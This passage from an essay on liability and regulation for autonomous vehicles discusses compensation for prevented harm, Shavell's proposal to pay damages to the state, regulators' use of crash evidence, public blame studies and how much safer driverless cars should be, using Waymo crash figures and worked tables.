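Instead of reducing damages, the law could require people who benefit from prevented harm to pay whoever prevented it. *Negative liability* (2009) starts from the idea that if people who harm others should pay compensation, people who benefit others should in theory receive it. The article attributes the lack of such a general rule to problems of intent, incentives and evidence.

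The evidence problem is especially severe for driverless cars. Waymo estimates that it avoided 841 injury crashes, but nobody can identify the people who would have been hurt in order to charge them, and most would reasonably object to paying for a service they had not requested. A government could pay the company from taxes, but it would first have to settle the disputes about the benchmark and displaced miles. A payment per crash avoided would also give the company a reason to argue for a higher human crash rate.

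The law allows payment for some unrequested benefits when the beneficiary is known. FindLaw, a legal reference site, notes that physicians often recover a reasonable fee for emergency treatment of unconscious patients. Courts sometimes compensate other rescuers for their expenses, but they deny payment to many people who provide unrequested services.

The law could also reduce what a company pays for harm because the company receives so little of the benefit. *The Proportional Internalization Principle in Private Law* (2019) argues that private law can create efficient incentives if each actor bears the same share of the costs it creates as it receives of the benefits. Suppose a fleet causes $10 million of harm and prevents $30 million. With full liability and no payment for the benefit, the company loses $10 million, though society gains $20 million. If the company bore half the harm and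 received half the benefit, it would gain $10 million, so it would at least have an incentive to run the fleet.

This reasoning doesn't justify cutting a company's liability when it receives nothing for the people it protects. Equal proportions would then mean no liability, and the company would have no financial reason to prevent crashes. In practice, companies receive part of the benefit through lower claims and passengers who will pay more for a safer ride.

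### Damages paid to the state

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) proposes a scheme for roads on which all vehicles are autonomous. It would reward prevention without calculating avoided crashes. Under ordinary strict liability, a company pays for harm its vehicle causes whether or not it was careless. Shavell thinks this would give companies too little incentive for safety when two vehicles collide.

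In his example, two people each lose $25,000 in a collision, for a total cost of $50,000. Under strict liability, each compensates the other, so each still pays $25,000, the same amount they would have lost without any liability. Making the manufacturers pay doesn't solve the problem, because they would pass their expected costs on to customers, who would also receive compensation for their own losses.

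Shavell would have each side pay its $25,000 in damages to the state and also bear its own $25,000 loss. Each would then save the full $50,000 cost of the collision by avoiding it. Manufacturers could charge a fee per mile to cover their payments, which would make customers consider both how safe a car is and how far they travel in it. A fault rule would do less to discourage extra travel, since a company with a reasonably safe car would owe nothing for the additional crashes.

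Victims would receive no damages from the other side, so they would depend on their own insurance. Shavell considers insurance a cheaper way to compensate victims than the courts. Both sides would also have a reason to hide a crash, because together they would save $50,000 in payments to the state. Shavell expects electronic records from autonomous vehicles to prevent this.

Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Verhicles?*, calls the scheme so "outlandish" that lawmakers are highly unlikely to adopt it. Wagner notes that if Shavell is right, legal systems have gone in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years by making wrongdoers compensate their victims. Wagner suggests that a government that wanted a similar effect could abolish ordinary liability and impose fines.

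Charging autonomous vehicles, but not human drivers, the full cost of their crashes could discourage safer cars while human drivers remain on the road. Suppose every injury crash costs $100,000, with half the loss falling on each side. Human drivers would effectively bear $50,000 per crash, while autonomous vehicles would bear the full $100,000.

| Vehicle | Injury crashes per million miles | Share of cost borne | Cost per mile |
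|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | 3.77 | Half | 18.9 cents |
| Autonomous, 40% safer | 2.26 | All | 22.6 cents |
| Autonomous, at Waymo's rate | 0.67 | All | 6.7 cents |

A fleet with Waymo's record would still have a large advantage, but a vehicle that was only 40% safer than human drivers would be more expensive to run than a human-driven one. Applying the same rule to autonomous vehicles and human drivers would remove this distortion. Shavell argues that the scheme could in principle cover human drivers too, but their crashes would be easier to hide.

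Public Citizen's *Manufacturers’ liability for crashes in automated vehicles* presents a more conventional alternative, in which manufacturers would be strictly liable for crashes and victims would receive compensation. Its advocates expect rules about driver negligence and product defects to become obsolete once automated vehicles dominate the roads. The manufacturer would save money on every claim it prevented, but by Shavell's reasoning it would save less than the full social benefit.

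### What regulators do with the evidence

The main rules in 2026 give estimates of avoided crashes a limited role in vehicle approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve driving systems before they go on the road. NHTSA can exempt a vehicle from a standard, and one ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles without one. The exemption covers equipment, for example by allowing a vehicle to have no steering wheel, and doesn't certify how well the system drives.

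A manufacturer has to recall and fix vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if those vehicles are safer than average overall. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a hypothetical fleet that reduces pedestrian deaths by 90%, but all the remaining deaths happen because its cars roll through stop signs. A Tesla recall inspired the example. A regulator could welcome the reduction in deaths and still insist that the company fix how its cars behave at stop signs.

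NHTSA can't use its crash reports to calculate avoided crashes without fleet mileage. The agency also can't settle its investigation of the Santa Monica collision by looking at Waymo's record on other streets.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act addresses prevented harm more explicitly, through its aim of making roads safer overall. But the British and United Nations standards both compare a vehicle with a competent human driver, so an authority can approve a vehicle before anyone knows how many crashes it will avoid on the road.

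In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving came closer to judging the technology by its total effect on harm. Koopman and Widen quote its view that licensing automated systems is not justifiable unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm" compared with human driving. The commission accepted that some unavoidable risks could remain if the overall balance was positive. This is an ethical principle, and an authority applying it would still need a way to estimate the balance.

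There are good reasons not to let a company offset a new danger with the crashes it has already prevented. Koopman and Widen point out that one faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet before the company withdrew it. They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which automatic emergency braking makes a car safer and an automated driving feature makes it more dangerous, but the car is still safer than average overall. A regulator that looked only at the total would miss that the car would be safer without the driving feature.

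### Blame for driverless cars

Jurors, customers and voters also judge companies. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments on crashes that were not the autonomous vehicle's fault. Participants still considered its maker more liable than the maker of a human-driven car in the same position. They paid more attention to the autonomous vehicle, which led them to imagine ways it might have avoided the crash.

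These participants made a selective counterfactual judgement. Someone judging the Venice Boulevard crash this way might imagine the Waymo swerving in time without asking whether a human driver could have done so. A reaction that only a machine could achieve is relevant to improving the machine, but it is a poor reason to treat an ordinary driver and a driverless car differently.

In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants rated how much the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, its manufacturer and the government were each to blame for collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user but a lot on the manufacturer and the government. They also blamed the government more when the outcome was severe.

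The Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that manufacturers may get much of the blame for crashes of partly automated vehicles, even when a person is supposed to supervise. People tend to blame an automated system more than a human driver for the same action with the same consequences. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, connect these judgements to how capable people believe the vehicle is. Advertising a car as an exceptional driver could therefore affect how people judge it after a crash.

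In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai found that participants in China and South Korea held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for harm than passengers in ordinary taxis. Participants expected the occupants to have foreseen the possible consequences of using a driverless car, though they didn't think the occupants had more control over the driving than taxi passengers did.

Such attitudes can raise a fleet's costs if jurors share them. In the earlier example, an insurer paid an $8,000 claim because fighting it would have cost $13,000 on average. If jurors' suspicion of driverless cars raised the chance of losing from 10% to 25%, that average would rise to $17,500. The insurer would have more reason to settle, and a claimant could hold out for more. A fleet could then pay more per claim than human drivers do, which would offset some of the saving from fewer claims.

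People who blame an autonomous vehicle for a crash may still give it credit for preventing others. A participant who reads about one collision has little reason to think about the many that didn't happen. A better test of credit would show everyone the same crash but tell only half of them how often the fleet crashes compared with human drivers. Researchers could then ask separately who should compensate the victim, whether the company was careless and whether the cars should stay on the road. People might reasonably let the fleet's record affect only their answer to the last question.

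### How much safer is safe enough

Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, wants the public to judge autonomous vehicles by data over millions of miles, not by one viral video. In the association's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he said the standard should be "progress, not perfection" and contrasted the demand for flawless autonomous vehicles with the acceptance of more than 36,000 road deaths a year.

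Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* responded to the same research by arguing that beating human drivers is not enough. It pointed to harms that crash rates leave out, such as Waymos parking in bike lanes, passing school buses and blocking emergency vehicles. It also cited a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft vehicles, and an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers.

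These arguments partly address different decisions. If someone is going to travel by car, the human crash rate is the relevant comparison, and Adkins is right that one video can't replace it. A city deciding whether to spend money on buses or encourage robotaxis also has to compare robotaxis with public transport. But that comparison doesn't show that banning robotaxis would make people safer, because many passengers might return to human-driven cars.

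People also disagree about how large an improvement to require. Koopman and Widen cite a report by Kalra and Groves that popularised the idea of deploying vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers. They also cite 2018 research by Liu and colleagues suggesting that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept them only at a hundred times as safe.

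| Standard | Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 1,023 |
| 10% safer | 921 |
| Twice as safe | 512 |
| Four to five times as safe | 205 to 256 |
| Waymo's record | 182 |
| A hundred times as safe | 10 |

By this measure Waymo is about 5.6 times as safe as the human drivers in its benchmark. It passes every standard in the table except the strictest, though a lower benchmark would change that. Without adjusting for unreported crashes and location, Waymo would appear only about three times as safe. Even the strictest standard would allow ten injury crashes, and the people hurt in them could still ask why they happened.

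If a fleet is five times as safe as human drivers and would replace their miles, keeping it off the road until it achieves a hundredfold improvement allows crashes that it would have prevented. But if the company could make the fleet ten times as safe at little expense, the fleet's present advantage is no reason to put off the work.

### When different people gain and lose

A fleet can reduce total harm while making one group less safe. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of an autonomous vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The public may not accept it, even though it saves 900 lives on balance. Koopman and Widen also imagine a technology that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses.

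Part of the objection is that the people exposed to the new danger may get none of the benefit. A robotaxi passenger chooses the ride and can benefit from its convenience and safety, while a cyclist on the same street made no such choice. Similarly, early deployment can expose today's road users to extra risk so that companies can develop safer vehicles for future road users.

European Commission advisers recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if total harm falls. In Britain, the Law Commissions recommended in 2022 that automated vehicles should not transfer risk to vulnerable groups. Applying these principles requires separate crash rates for each group of road users. The three Waymo crashes with cyclists in the IIHS study are too few to show whether cyclists faced a higher risk.

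Regulators would also have to decide how finely to divide people and situations. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* uses the term "risk hot spots" for concentrations of crashes that involve a vulnerable group, a traffic violation or a particular design fault. If analysts examine enough small groups, some will appear worse off by chance. A known fault, such as failing to recognise road workers, needs attention sooner than an unexplained increase from two crashes to three.

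Suppose that replacing human drivers with an automated fleet would change a region's serious injuries as follows:

| Road users | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 700 | 200 |
| Pedestrians | 200 | 180 |
| Cyclists | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

The fleet fails the principle that no group should be worse off, because it seriously injures 20 more cyclists a year. If the company can correct the fault immediately, it has no reason to leave cyclists at risk. The decision is harder if the correction takes a year, because suspending the fleet for that year would spare 20 cyclists a serious injury but leave 520 other people to suffer one. A regulator might reasonably let the cars keep running, with limits on streets that many cyclists use, and require the company to pay every injured cyclist in full.
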